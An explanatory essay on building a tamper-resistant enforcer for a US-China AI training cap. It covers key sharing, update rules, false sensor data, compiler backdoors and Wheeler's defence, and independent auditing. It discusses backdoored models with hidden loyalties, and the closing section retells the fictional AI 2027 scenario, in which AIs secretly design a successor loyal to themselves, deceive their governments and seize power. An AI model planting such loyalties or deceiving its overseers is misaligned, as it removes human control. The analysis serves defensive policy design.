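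A model can also develop weaknesses that nobody planted. The TrojAI teams found that models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted backdoors. After joint training, each government would have a full copy of the enforcer's model and could secretly search it for records that produce the wrong verdict. The side with more computing power or better researchers might find one first. The two sides could prevent this by sealing the final weights so that neither had a copy, but then neither could recompute the end of the training run or keep auditing the model at home.

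### Using a smaller model

A small model with one narrow job would be easier to check. It could classify power and network records as AI training or other work, without reading a treaty or talking to anyone. In the TrojAI programme, models far larger than their tasks required gave attackers more room to hide a backdoor. Weight analysis also works best on small models. If training takes minutes, the two governments could train hundreds of models with different random numbers and look for any that behave differently. But those models would all share any fault in the agreed data.

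Using a small model would not by itself rule out a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty took hold equally well in models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors work in networks much simpler than any language model. However, a poisoned document would be easier to find in a small training dataset, because inspectors could read a much larger share of it.

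A narrow model has less opportunity to act on a hidden loyalty, because its task doesn't require identifying the country it is checking. The two sides could remove names, languages and locations from the records, but other clues would remain. The American power grid runs at 60 hertz and the Chinese grid at 50, so a detailed power record could reveal the country by itself. Engineers would have to remove that signal too, then test whether a second model could still identify the country from what was left. If it could, the enforcer's model might be able to as well.

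## Who controls the enforcer once it is running

On the day the United States and China switch on their enforcer, both may have good evidence that its rules, chips and trained model are sound. That evidence will be less reliable a year later, because by then one country could have gathered enough secret keys to rewrite the rules, pushed through an update that favours it, fed the enforcer false data, or taken over the building where it runs.

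### Sharing the keys

Anyone who holds the key that signs the enforcer's updates can replace its rules. Neither government would leave that key with the other, or with a single official of its own who might sell it. They could instead use threshold control, in which *n* people or organisations share the power to sign and signing requires any *k* of them to act together.

One method splits a single key into shares. Suppose the key is 50, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random straight line that has the value 50 at zero, such as 50 + 20*s*, and gives the holders its values at *s* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 70, 90 and 110. Any two holders can find the line from their points and read its value at zero. One holder can't, because a line through a single point could have any value at zero. To require three holders, the computer uses a curve that takes three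 points to determine.

With this method, the whole key exists in one place when the computer splits it and when the holders put it back together. Petrie and Aarne propose an update procedure for AI chips that avoids this. Each approver, a party whose signature is needed to change the rules, has its own key, and the chip stores the matching public keys. When new software arrives, the chip calculates its hash, checks each signature against the stored keys, and installs the software once it has valid signatures from *k* different approvers.

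The threshold *k* determines who can act and who can block. If Americans hold four of seven keys and Chinese officials hold three, a threshold of three lets either country act alone. With four keys each and a threshold of five, neither can act alone, but either can block every change by refusing to sign. When only two rivals hold keys, any threshold that stops each from acting alone also lets each block the other. They could bring in keyholders from other countries. If the Americans, the Chinese and the outsiders each had three keys and the threshold was five, no group could act alone and none could block the other two. But the outsiders could then join one rival to overrule the other.

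A high threshold also makes accidents more damaging. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It held the vote again with a threshold of two out of three. A government could also pretend to have lost its part of a key, and its rival would find that hard to disprove.

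### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Threshold control already protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To stop forgers from sending people to false addresses, operators sign their records, and the operators at each level vouch for the keys used at the level below. A single root key sits at the top, and a thief who had it could vouch for false records anywhere in the system.

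ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key and keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at guarded sites. Verisign, the company that maintains the list of top-level domains such as .org, changes its own signing key every three months. The root key has to sign each new one, so key signing ceremonies also take place every three months, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.

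ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to use the key:

- a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who together can enter the safe room;
- two safe controllers, who give access to the devices and to the material that activates them;
- three of the seven Crypto Officers, whose physical keys open the deposit boxes that hold this material.

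The Crypto Officers come from the wider internet community. They also watch the ceremony and report on whether it went properly, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. If the devices fail, five of seven other people can combine their shares to decrypt a backup.

The ceremony on 12 August 2026 took place in El Segundo, California. Its two tasks were to sign Verisign's key for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old devices (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). The organisers broadcast it live and posted the recording. They also publish their ceremonies' scripts, audit logs and photographs, along with independent auditors' reports, on IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page.

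ICANN calculates that if 5 per cent of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. That figure depends on other roles as well as the Crypto Officers, since the chance that at least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. But the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. A government can put pressure on several of its citizens at once, so two rivals could not rely on the same figure.

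The IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) page places the April ceremony at ICANN's other site, in Culpeper, Virginia. Having two sites protects the key from a fire, but not from the American government, which has authority over both. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* (2008) would have divided the key among several organisations, which is closer to what rivals would need.

Replacing a root key is slow because computers worldwide have to learn the new one. The first replacement came after eight years, and CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes the second as a multi-year process due to finish in October 2026. ICANN has a separate emergency plan in case somebody steals or loses the key. An enforcer would also need an emergency plan, and a fast one, because thieves with enough keys could use their first update to remove the rightful approvers from the list.

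### Who may change the rules

The parties can't avoid this danger by banning updates, because engineers will find bugs and the cap will go out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year, so a fixed cap would permit increasingly capable models.

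For flexHEG chips, which carry a processor that enforces agreed rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic scheme for updates:

1. Every approver has to sign a change to the rules.
2. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a current version locks down.
3. A majority of approvers can extend the life of the current version.

Requiring every approver's signature prevents some approvers from ganging up on another, for example by voting to slow down a type of chip that only one country uses. Expiry prevents a country from ignoring an update that tightens the rules. Letting a majority grant extensions prevents one approver from threatening to let every chip lock down unless the others give it what it wants. That threat would be most dangerous from a country that had secretly freed its own chips, because the lockdown would then affect only its rivals.

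Even if old versions expire, a country can delay an update until the last day. Suppose the approvers agree on 1 March to halve the training cap, and the old version lasts until 31 May. A country that waits keeps the old cap for three months, while countries that updated promptly can't go back. With 10,000 chips, the late country would have time for three runs of 10^25 operations. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this delay, and Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions. But data centres would then have to install updates more often, including those that stay off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to these offline sites over one-way links, which let nothing out.

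The chips also need a trustworthy clock. If they measure only how long they have been working, an owner could leave them idle and save the permitted time for later.

Extensions create another opportunity to cheat. If a single signature were enough, a country could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority of approvers to sign makes this harder. Chips could also report which version of the rules they are using, although a country might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

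The scheme works badly if the United States and China are the only approvers. A majority would require both, so either country could lock down every chip by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough, neither could do that, but each could secretly keep the old rules. With a third approver, one country could no longer block an extension alone. But any two could, and they could use that threat to make demands of the third.

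### What a veto costs

When every approver has a veto, the one most willing to take risks sets the policy. Suppose three approvers would accept up to a 1, 3 and 10 per cent chance of disaster, respectively, before restricting a new kind of training. If they agree on how likely disaster is, the restriction will pass only when they put the chance above 10 per cent. Adding approvers makes abuse less likely, but it also slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a very high risk.

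Voting would be faster. If members had ten votes between them and a change needed seven, a state would need four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to protect themselves, which would give them vetoes again. Smaller states could share a seat as a single approver.

The parties could also make some changes easier than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within an agreed range. For example, a simple majority could set the cap anywhere between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The safest rule would require every signature for an update that changes who approves later updates, because a group that passed such an update could control the enforcer from then on.

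A signature also offers little protection if the approvers haven't examined what they are signing. Each new version could contain a hidden flaw or a retrained model with a secret loyalty, so they would have to repeat many of their original checks. They might have only three months to do this, whereas British inspectors still had trouble matching Huawei's code to its products after nearly a decade.

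Some governments might welcome deadlock, because if AI development could continue only with the consent of every major power, each would have a say in a technology that might endanger them all. But they would probably accept this only if the AI systems their hospitals and banks already used kept running when negotiations failed.

### Permissions that no update can remove

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a baseline ruleset that would allow some computing to continue whatever the approvers did. Chips whose rules had expired would fall back on this baseline instead of locking down completely. Small groups of chips with slow outside connections could run anything, while larger groups could run particular programs the authorities had permanently approved, such as a well-tested model answering questions. A country that refused to sign an update would lose its ability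 to train advanced models but could keep using the ones it had.

Because nobody could force owners to replace the baseline, any mistake in it would be permanent. The authorities might approve a model that looked safe but turned out to help people make weapons, and they could not withdraw the approval. A baseline that allowed too much would leave the enforcer with little power, while one that allowed too little would hardly protect anyone. Aarne and Petrie thought the baseline would be too difficult to build into the earliest chips.

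The parties might also try to limit how the rules can change. They would probably want to ban rules that put a particular state at a disadvantage, but a chip can't test for that when negotiators disagree about what counts as neutral. A simpler restriction is a ratchet, which only lets the rules become looser. Engineers could create one by making updates optional, because owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. The rules would have to start very strict, perhaps with a ban on all large computations, and add exceptions over time. But the parties could never tighten them, even if better methods made small training runs dangerous, and owners could refuse updates that fixed security holes they benefited from.

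### False data

An enforcer whose keys and rules are intact will still reach false verdicts if somebody deceives it about what the chips are doing. Suppose the treaty counts every operation that contributed to a model, including those in earlier runs. A laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, takes it out of the data centre, and brings it back disguised as training text. The chips treat the text as new data and start counting from zero, so they correctly report that the second run is below the cap but omit the earlier operations.

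To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data. A single running total could count the same operations twice. If one chip performed 2,000 operations and sent the result to a second, which performed 1,000 more and sent it back, the first chip would add the reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure was 3,000. Separate counts for a million chips would need only about 30 megabytes.

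Data from outside the system would need an explanation. Auditors could inspect the data, confirm that people had written it, and publish its hash for the chips to check. Alternatively, the chips could accept the data after a delay of several months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, a laboratory would need at least 30 months to reach ten times the cap by restarting from saved models. The chips could accept small amounts of unexplained data immediately if they kept track of the total.

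A host can also deceive sensors. If the enforcer estimates computing from a site's electricity use, the host could run a second cable around the meter. Having the meter sign and number its readings would stop anyone from altering them or resending old ones undetected. But a signature proves only where a reading came from. The meter would still sign accurate readings while most of the power bypassed it.

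An enforcer is harder to deceive if it draws on several independent sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips with network taps, simple physical sensors and whistleblower programmes. A host would have to make its false story match all of them. The parties could also keep records and examine them again with better software. A country that fooled the enforcer this year would then risk exposure later, although that might not deter one that expected to have won the race by then.

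The monitor may want to falsify data too, because a false alarm could shut down its rival's data centres. Suppose the United States and China each have a meter at a site in Texas. If the enforcer acts when either meter shows a breach, China could stop the site by rigging its own meter. If the enforcer acts only when both show one, the Americans could protect a forbidden run by rigging theirs. Sending inspectors when the meters disagree would be better than either rule.

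The two countries' intelligence services would supply evidence that does not pass through the enforcer's sensors. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for attempts to get around the chips and report what they find to the joint body, as they do with nuclear technology. A satellite photograph or a defector could reveal a site that has no sensors. But an agency may refuse to explain how it knows something, and it may be wrong or lying. If the agencies' reports went straight into the enforcer, either country's spies could switch off the other's computers.

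It would be safer for such reports to lead to an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a place it suspects.

Suspicion could ruin the agreement even if all the monitoring data were accurate. Barnett points out that states may stop relying on monitoring if they think somebody has probably subverted it. As a last resort, they could turn off their AI chips and let their rivals' inspectors confirm that the power is off. That is much easier to check than what a running chip is doing, but the shutdown would also end the income from AI systems that everyone considers safe.

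### Where to put the enforcer

Some of the enforcer's computers may have to be in a single country, whose police could enter the building. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for automated legal infrastructure, compares choosing where to put the computers to choosing which country's courts will hear a dispute. It concludes that a system run by one party is not neutral, and that using one would require a justification and the other party's agreement.

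If the enforcer were in Texas, the Americans could cut its power, block its messages or pressure its staff. A tamper-proof enclosure might wipe the keys before anyone could misuse them, but this would also disable the enforcer, which might be the Americans' only aim.

Hosting the enforcer in a third country would keep both rivals' police out of the building. But the host would have its own interests, as customers of the Swiss firm Crypto AG discovered, and a small country might struggle to resist pressure from a great power. The enforcer would also depend on cables through other countries to reach the data centres.

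The rivals could instead run one copy of the enforcer in each country. If both copies have the same software, receive the same signed data and calculate in exactly the same way, they must reach the same verdict. Different verdicts would mean that something was wrong with at least one copy, but the rivals wouldn't know which. If the enforcer acted only when both copies agreed, each country could avoid punishment by disabling its own copy. If one copy were enough, a country that captured the copy on its territory could use it against its rival. Adding a third copy elsewhere and requiring two to agree would stop either country from doing these things alone, but the third copy's host would have the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed.

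FlexHEG chips reduce the need for a central site because each chip enforces the rules on itself. But some designs still rely on outside computers. For example, a chip can confirm that it is in a permitted country by measuring how quickly a nearby trusted server answers. Whoever runs the server could disable the chip by not answering. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out particular chips, and the chips could accept answers from several countries' servers.

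Governments may prefer to keep the power to punish at home. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems in use, expects off-switches to operate under each country's own law, with an international agreement only harmonising them. The countries would share an authority that checked evidence from the chips. This would be easier to negotiate but would leave each government to punish its own violations.

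### How Danish farmers priced their contracts

Firms that don't trust each other can sometimes avoid giving one central site access to everyone's data. In January 2008, three organisations jointly ran an auction in which Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production contracts, and none of the three could read the bids on its own. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the auction in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* as the first large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

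Several thousand farmers sold their beets to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed them. The European Union had sharply cut its support for sugar beet, so contracts needed to move to the farms that could still grow it most profitably. But Danisco could have learned something about a farmer's finances from a bid and used it when renegotiating prices. The farmers couldn't leave Danisco out, because it administered the contracts, and some contracts were security for debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy to handle the bids would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to approve its security rules.

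Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each ran one of three servers, which were ordinary laptops. Farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Software on their own computers split each number into shares, as in the example of the key, and encrypted the shares for the servers.

The servers could add numbers without reading them. Suppose one farmer wants to buy 50 tons and another wants 30. The shares of 50 are 70, 90 and 110, and the shares of 30 are 25, 20 and 15. Each server adds its two shares, giving 95, 110 and 125. These lie on a line whose value at zero is 80, the correct total. By exchanging more messages, the servers could also determine whether demand or supply was larger at a given price without learning either total. They started in the middle of the price range and halved the range with each comparison, so about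 12 comparisons were enough.

The auction had 1,229 bidders, and Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports some 2,400 bids. Farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. The operators learned the price and how much each farmer would trade at that price, and they could open a few bids near it if supply and demand did not match exactly. The rest stayed secret. In a survey, 78 per cent of the farmers who answered agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. The organisers later ran the auction again, also successfully.

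The method protected the bids only if no two operators colluded, since any two could have combined their shares and read everything. It also relied on all three following the procedure, which was a reasonable expectation in Denmark because none of them seriously suspected the others of planning an attack. Two rival states could not rely on this, so they would need methods that also catch an operator who cheats, and these take more computing. Each state would also try to recruit the third operator.

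The auction also didn't face the same problem with false data that an enforcer would, because a bid is a promise to trade and can't misstate a fact as a power reading can. Companies that agreed to limit their total computing could use the auction's method to add up their figures without revealing them to each other, but they would still need evidence that each figure was true. Calculating a large trained model's verdict with this method would be much harder than calculating a sum.

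Bogetoft and colleagues considered sending all the bids to one secure machine. They argued that somebody would still have to install, administer, update and back up the machine, and that parties with conflicting interests would have to agree on who did it. They preferred using secure hardware to protect each party's own server.

### Switching it off and leaving

Data centre owners control what reaches their chips, so they could block a message telling the chips to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires, so that the chips stop unless somebody renews it. The number of signatures the licence needs then determines who can switch off whose chips.

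| Who must sign the licence | Who can stop a country's chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two governments | Both together | Either one alone |
| Both governments | Either one alone | Both together |
| Any two of three governments | Any two that refuse | Any two that sign |

If one country's signature is enough to renew a chip's licence, the United States can keep renewing its own, and the off-switch is useless against an American government that breaks the treaty. If both countries must sign, China can stop American data centres by letting their licences run out, perhaps during an unrelated crisis.

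The parties also need a way to switch off the enforcer. Suppose a faulty update makes it mistake American weather forecasting for forbidden training and shut down the forecasters' computers. If a repair needed China's signature, China would have little reason to hurry. But if the United States could disable the enforcer on its own, it could also do so when it wanted to cheat.

One compromise would let either country suspend the enforcer, but doing so would immediately release both countries' chips and notify both governments. Neither could use the suspension to gain a secret lead. But a country that was already ahead might want to return to an open race, and it could do so at any time.

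Fixed-term commitments would give the rival more warning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes this arrangement, in which each country locks its own chips to the agreed rules for a set time and can't release them early. Each does so only if the other does the same, and both renew before the term ends. If the term were a year and renewal came after six months, a country that didn't renew would give its rival six months' notice.

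A party would find it difficult to leave by making unrestricted chips because, as Aarne and Petrie note, no country currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones. The parties could deliberately keep it that way, which would make their promises more believable but also make joining more frightening for a government unsure of the enforcer.

Each government would like to be able to leave the treaty easily while its rival stays bound, but an equal treaty has to give both the same exit terms. Requiring six months' notice protects a country whose rival wants to restart the race. But if the rival has captured the enforcer, the same rule makes the country leave its data centres under the enforcer's control for up to a year. The treaty could allow a faster exit for a country with evidence of capture, but someone both sides trusted would have to judge that evidence.

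## Who checks the builders and the auditors

Suppose American auditors spend a year examining the enforcer of the training cap and conclude that it is sound. They will have read its code on computers they did not build, used a compiler and microscope software written by others, and relied on colleagues for anything outside their own field. Any of these could have misled them. The government could order a second audit to check the first auditors and their tools, but somebody would then have to vouch for the second team's tools and colleagues.

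This chain of checks can go on forever, loop back on itself, as when two firms vouch for each other, or stop at a root of trust, which a party accepts without further checking. A government that has to decide needs the chain to stop, preferably after a few levels, because each level adds a chance of error. If a conclusion depends on ten levels, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60 per cent. The two rivals can have different roots of trust. The Americans can rely on American tools and the Chinese on Chinese ones, provided that both examine the same machine.

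Within one country, the government is usually the final check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the leading AI companies, and that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" have the power to withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The non-profit would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants who audit listed companies, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The United States and China have no government above them both that could do this.

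Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditors have to rely on the company's word. At the highest of the four levels, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing audits at the lowest level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. A rival state would have more ways to deceive an auditor than a company does.

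### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, showed how deep the regress can go. Its subject was the compiler for the programming language C. The compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing version to build each new one.

A compiler can therefore pass on information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example was the symbol \v, which stands for a character that computers store as the number 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, he first had to write the number 11 into its source code. Once he had compiled that version, he could replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already contained the number. Every later compiler would get the number from the one before it.

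He could hide a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the program would accept a password of his own as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source code. From then on, anyone who rebuilt the compiler with it from clean source code would get another rigged compiler.

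American and Chinese inspectors could be fooled in the same way. They could read every line of the enforcer's code, compile it separately, and get identical results, which the British did not manage for most of Huawei's products. But if both teams had used the same rigged compiler, both copies would contain the backdoor it inserted.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have hidden the backdoor at a lower level, such as a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to find. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of informal notes, he actually carried out the attack at work. Colleagues in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, the result of a small mistake in the backdoor that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

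### Wheeler's test with a second compiler

For years nobody had a practical defence. In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a short description of one, which uses a second compiler with a different history to check the first. Wheeler (2009) worked it out in full in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Suppose the Americans supply a compiler for the enforcer, along with the compiler's source code, and the Chinese suspect a backdoor. The Chinese have their own compiler for the same language. They would proceed as follows:

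1. They compile the American source code with the American compiler. The result should match the compiler they received, bit for bit. A rigged compiler would also pass this test, but a failure would tell them that they lack some file or setting.
2. They compile the same source code with the Chinese compiler. This gives them a second version of the American compiler.
3. They use this second version to compile the American source code again.
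4. They compare the result with the compiler that the Americans supplied.

The second version will not match the American original, because two compilers almost never translate a long program into the same machine instructions. But it should behave the same way. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. Two compilers will produce different instructions for it, but both versions will print 4. In step three, the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so that output should match an honest original exactly.

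If the Americans had rigged their compiler, the two compiled versions would differ, because the backdoor would not be in the source code and nothing would cause the Chinese compiler to add it.

Wheeler tried the test on a small compiler that other researchers had built in two versions, one clean and one rigged. Both compiled a simple mathematical function identically, but the rigged one altered a login program while compiling it. The test reproduced the clean compiler exactly and exposed the rigged one. It also worked on GCC, a large and very widely used compiler.

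The Chinese don't have to trust their own compiler completely. It can be slow, have faults, or even contain a backdoor, as long as nothing in it affects this one job. The Americans can run the same test with a compiler of theirs, and either government could write a simple one in secret for the purpose. An attacker who wanted to fool both governments would have to put backdoors with exactly the same effect into every compiler that either might choose, before they chose. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one gap.

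If the Chinese use their own compiler only to check the American one, an attacker has to corrupt both. If they instead ignored the American compiler and compiled everything with their own, which might seem easier, the enforcer would depend on nobody ever corrupting the Chinese compiler.

The test requires good records. Wheeler found it hard to recreate the version of GCC that Red Hat had compiled for one release of the Linux operating system, even with the company's help, because suppliers do not always record exactly how they built their software. Even a different folder name can change the result. Two rivals could easily mistake such a difference for an attack, so they should record every setting from the start.

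A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. The source code may itself be malicious, and programmers have held contests to write harmful code that looks innocent. The two governments still have to read the source code, but after a match they can be confident that it corresponds to the actual compiler.

### Auditors from opposing sides

Each government will want its own experts to examine the enforcer, and the two governments may add a team from a third country. If each team misses a given flaw 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

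Now suppose that none of the teams can recognise 5 per cent of flaws, perhaps because they all use the same analysis software. Each team still misses 20 per cent of the remaining flaws. The chance that all three miss a flaw becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent, which is seven times as high. The governments might not notice the problem by testing the teams one at a time, since each team's own failure rate rises only from 20 to 24 per cent. Hiring more teams would hardly help, because the chance that they all miss a flaw can't fall below 5 per cent.

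John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this kind of overlap in the 1980s, when they had programmers write separate programs to one specification and ran the programs on a million test inputs. As Wheeler recounts, when one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. Some parts of a specification may be hard for everyone. Wheeler argues that the finding does not undermine his compiler test, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same elaborate backdoor by accident.

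The calculation also assumes that every team reports what it finds. If China planted the flaw, the Chinese team would keep quiet, and the Americans would be relying on two teams. If China also secretly controlled the third team, as the CIA controlled Crypto AG, the Americans could rely only on their own.

| Teams that would report the flaw | Chance that all of them miss it, independent mistakes | Chance that all of them miss it, shared blind spot |
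|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Two | 4% | 8.8% |
| One | 20% | 24% |

Brundage and colleagues recommend making auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company they might audit. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. These rules would protect the third team from ordinary commercial pressure, but an intelligence service that secretly owned the team would lie on the disclosure form. A government can be sure only of its own experts, the last row of the table, so it has good reason to spend the most on them.

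The two sides could check whether the teams share a blind spot by planting 100 flaws in a copy of the enforcer and counting how many escape every team. If the teams' mistakes are independent, about one flaw should escape. If six escape, the teams probably share a blind spot. But the people who invent the flaws may share it too, in which case they won't think to plant the flaws that the teams would miss.

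A rival's auditor may also invent flaws, for example to delay an agreement its government regrets. The parties could therefore require auditors to demonstrate each flaw they report, such as by providing a power record on which the enforcer gives the wrong verdict. Everyone can test the enforcer on that record, so nobody has to trust the team that found it. But such demonstrations can't show that the enforcer has no flaws.

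### Proofs that anyone can check

Finding that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes some work, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, whoever found it. Formal proofs have the same advantage. The author writes out every step in a precise language, and a fairly small program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The author could be a rival's engineer or an AI that nobody trusts. Each government could write its own checker, compile it with its own compiler, and run it on its own computers.

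Mathematicians have used proof checkers to settle doubts about arguments that people could not easily check. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its first proof, in 1976, relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand, and some mathematicians were uneasy about it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could confirm in full. Long human proofs can hide mistakes too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is about 15,000 pages long. Mathematicians announced it as complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Formal proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI has made writing them much faster.

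Few people could check 15,000 pages of proof by hand, but a proof checker can do it for them. The two governments could ask for similar proofs about the enforcer's code. One might show that the enforcer counts every operation a chip reports, and another that it never accepts an update without enough signatures.

People still have to read the statement that each proof establishes, because a proof checker can't determine whether the words match what the negotiators meant. If the statement is that the enforcer stops every run of more than 10^25 operations, the proof can be correct even though the attached definitions let a laboratory get around the limit by restarting from a saved model. A dishonest author could even define a "run" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, which would make the statement true of any program. The statement and its definitions are normally much shorter than the proof,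 so both sides can study them closely.

Proofs about code also reveal little about a trained model. They can show that a program carries out the model's calculations correctly, but not that the resulting verdicts are fair, unless someone first defines fairness mathematically. Even with a definition, a proof about billions of weights might be far too hard to find. *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* raises a similar objection to the idea that superintelligent AIs will cooperate by proving things about each other's source code, because that code will probably be a neural network, which formal methods handle badly. A reader replied that this might not be true of very advanced systems.

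In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by asking a powerful network to write an ordinary program, then verifying that program and using it instead of the network. He and his colleagues were verifying the messaging app Signal, which he said would be the first formally verified app of its kind. This approach would suit the parts of an enforcer that count operations and check signatures, but it would be harder to use for recognising training runs from power use, because nobody has an exact rule for the program to satisfy.

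### Physical facts and public dice

A proof checker runs on a chip, and the chip could be rigged too. Wheeler considered extending his test to chips and found several obstacles. The testers would need detailed plans, which manufacturers often keep secret even from the engineers who design the chips. They would also need a way to decide when two chips count as equal, since real chips have small, harmless defects. And a successful test would apply only to the chip tested. He thought a backdoor that passes itself on was less likely in hardware, because the machines that make chips work at too low a level to easily identify which designs to corrupt.

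Some chains of trust can end in a physical fact. A passive optical splitter is a piece of glass without electronics, so nobody has to trust its maker to know that it can't run a program. Similarly, if a chip answers a question within a thousandth of a second, the speed of light means it can be at most 150 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

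The measurement locates whatever device holds the chip's secret key, so the conclusion depends on the key staying secret as well as on physics. If somebody copies the key into a second device, a reply from that device will still obey the speed of light, but the chip itself could be in another country.

Randomness can also serve as a root of trust, as in the joint draws that pick which devices or parts of a training run to check. An American and a Chinese official could even make such a draw in public by each throwing a ten-sided die and keeping the last digit of the sum, which neither could control alone.

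The two sides can also choose the auditors by random draw. Suppose they agree on a list of 50 experts and draw five, but one government has secretly recruited five people on the list. The chance that the team includes at least one recruit is 42 per cent, but the chance that all five members are recruits is only about one in two million. A rule that lets any single member report a flaw would therefore be much harder to defeat than one that requires a majority. Random selection would not help if all 50 experts would miss the same flaw.

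### Consensus-1

An AI that helps train its successor could pass on a hidden loyalty that appears nowhere in the instructions, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, describes company executives ordering their AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to them, and repeating this until loyal AIs are everywhere. This process is less reliable than Thompson's, because a compiler copies its backdoor exactly, while an AI has to instil the loyalty through training.

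Wheeler's defence is also hard to apply to AI training. If an American AI and a Chinese AI each prepared the training material for a new model, the resulting models would differ even if neither AI had tampered with the material, so comparing them would not show whether tampering had occurred.

The scenario has two endings, and in both of them the United States and China replace their AIs with a jointly built one, Consensus-1.

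In the first ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that its own safety team suspects. That AI, Agent-4, designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. China's AI also has its own goals. In 2029 the two AIs propose Consensus-1 and design it together, along with the hardware it runs on. Its official goal is for both countries to flourish. International monitors watch as the Americans replace their old AI, and China follows a similar procedure. But Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

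In the second ending, the Americans shut down Agent-4 and develop more transparent models, leading to Safer-4, which obeys a committee of American officials and executives. China's DeepCent-2 is still secretly disloyal. In July 2028 the two AIs negotiate a generous public treaty and a hidden one that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the hidden treaty, whatever orders it later receives. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Consensus-1 therefore serves the American leadership and DeepCent-2. Around 2030, China's own AIs help bring down the Chinese government.

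The inspections work in both endings, in that the agreed AI, Consensus-1, replaces the old ones. They confirm that the machines are running Consensus-1, but they don't show whose interests it serves.

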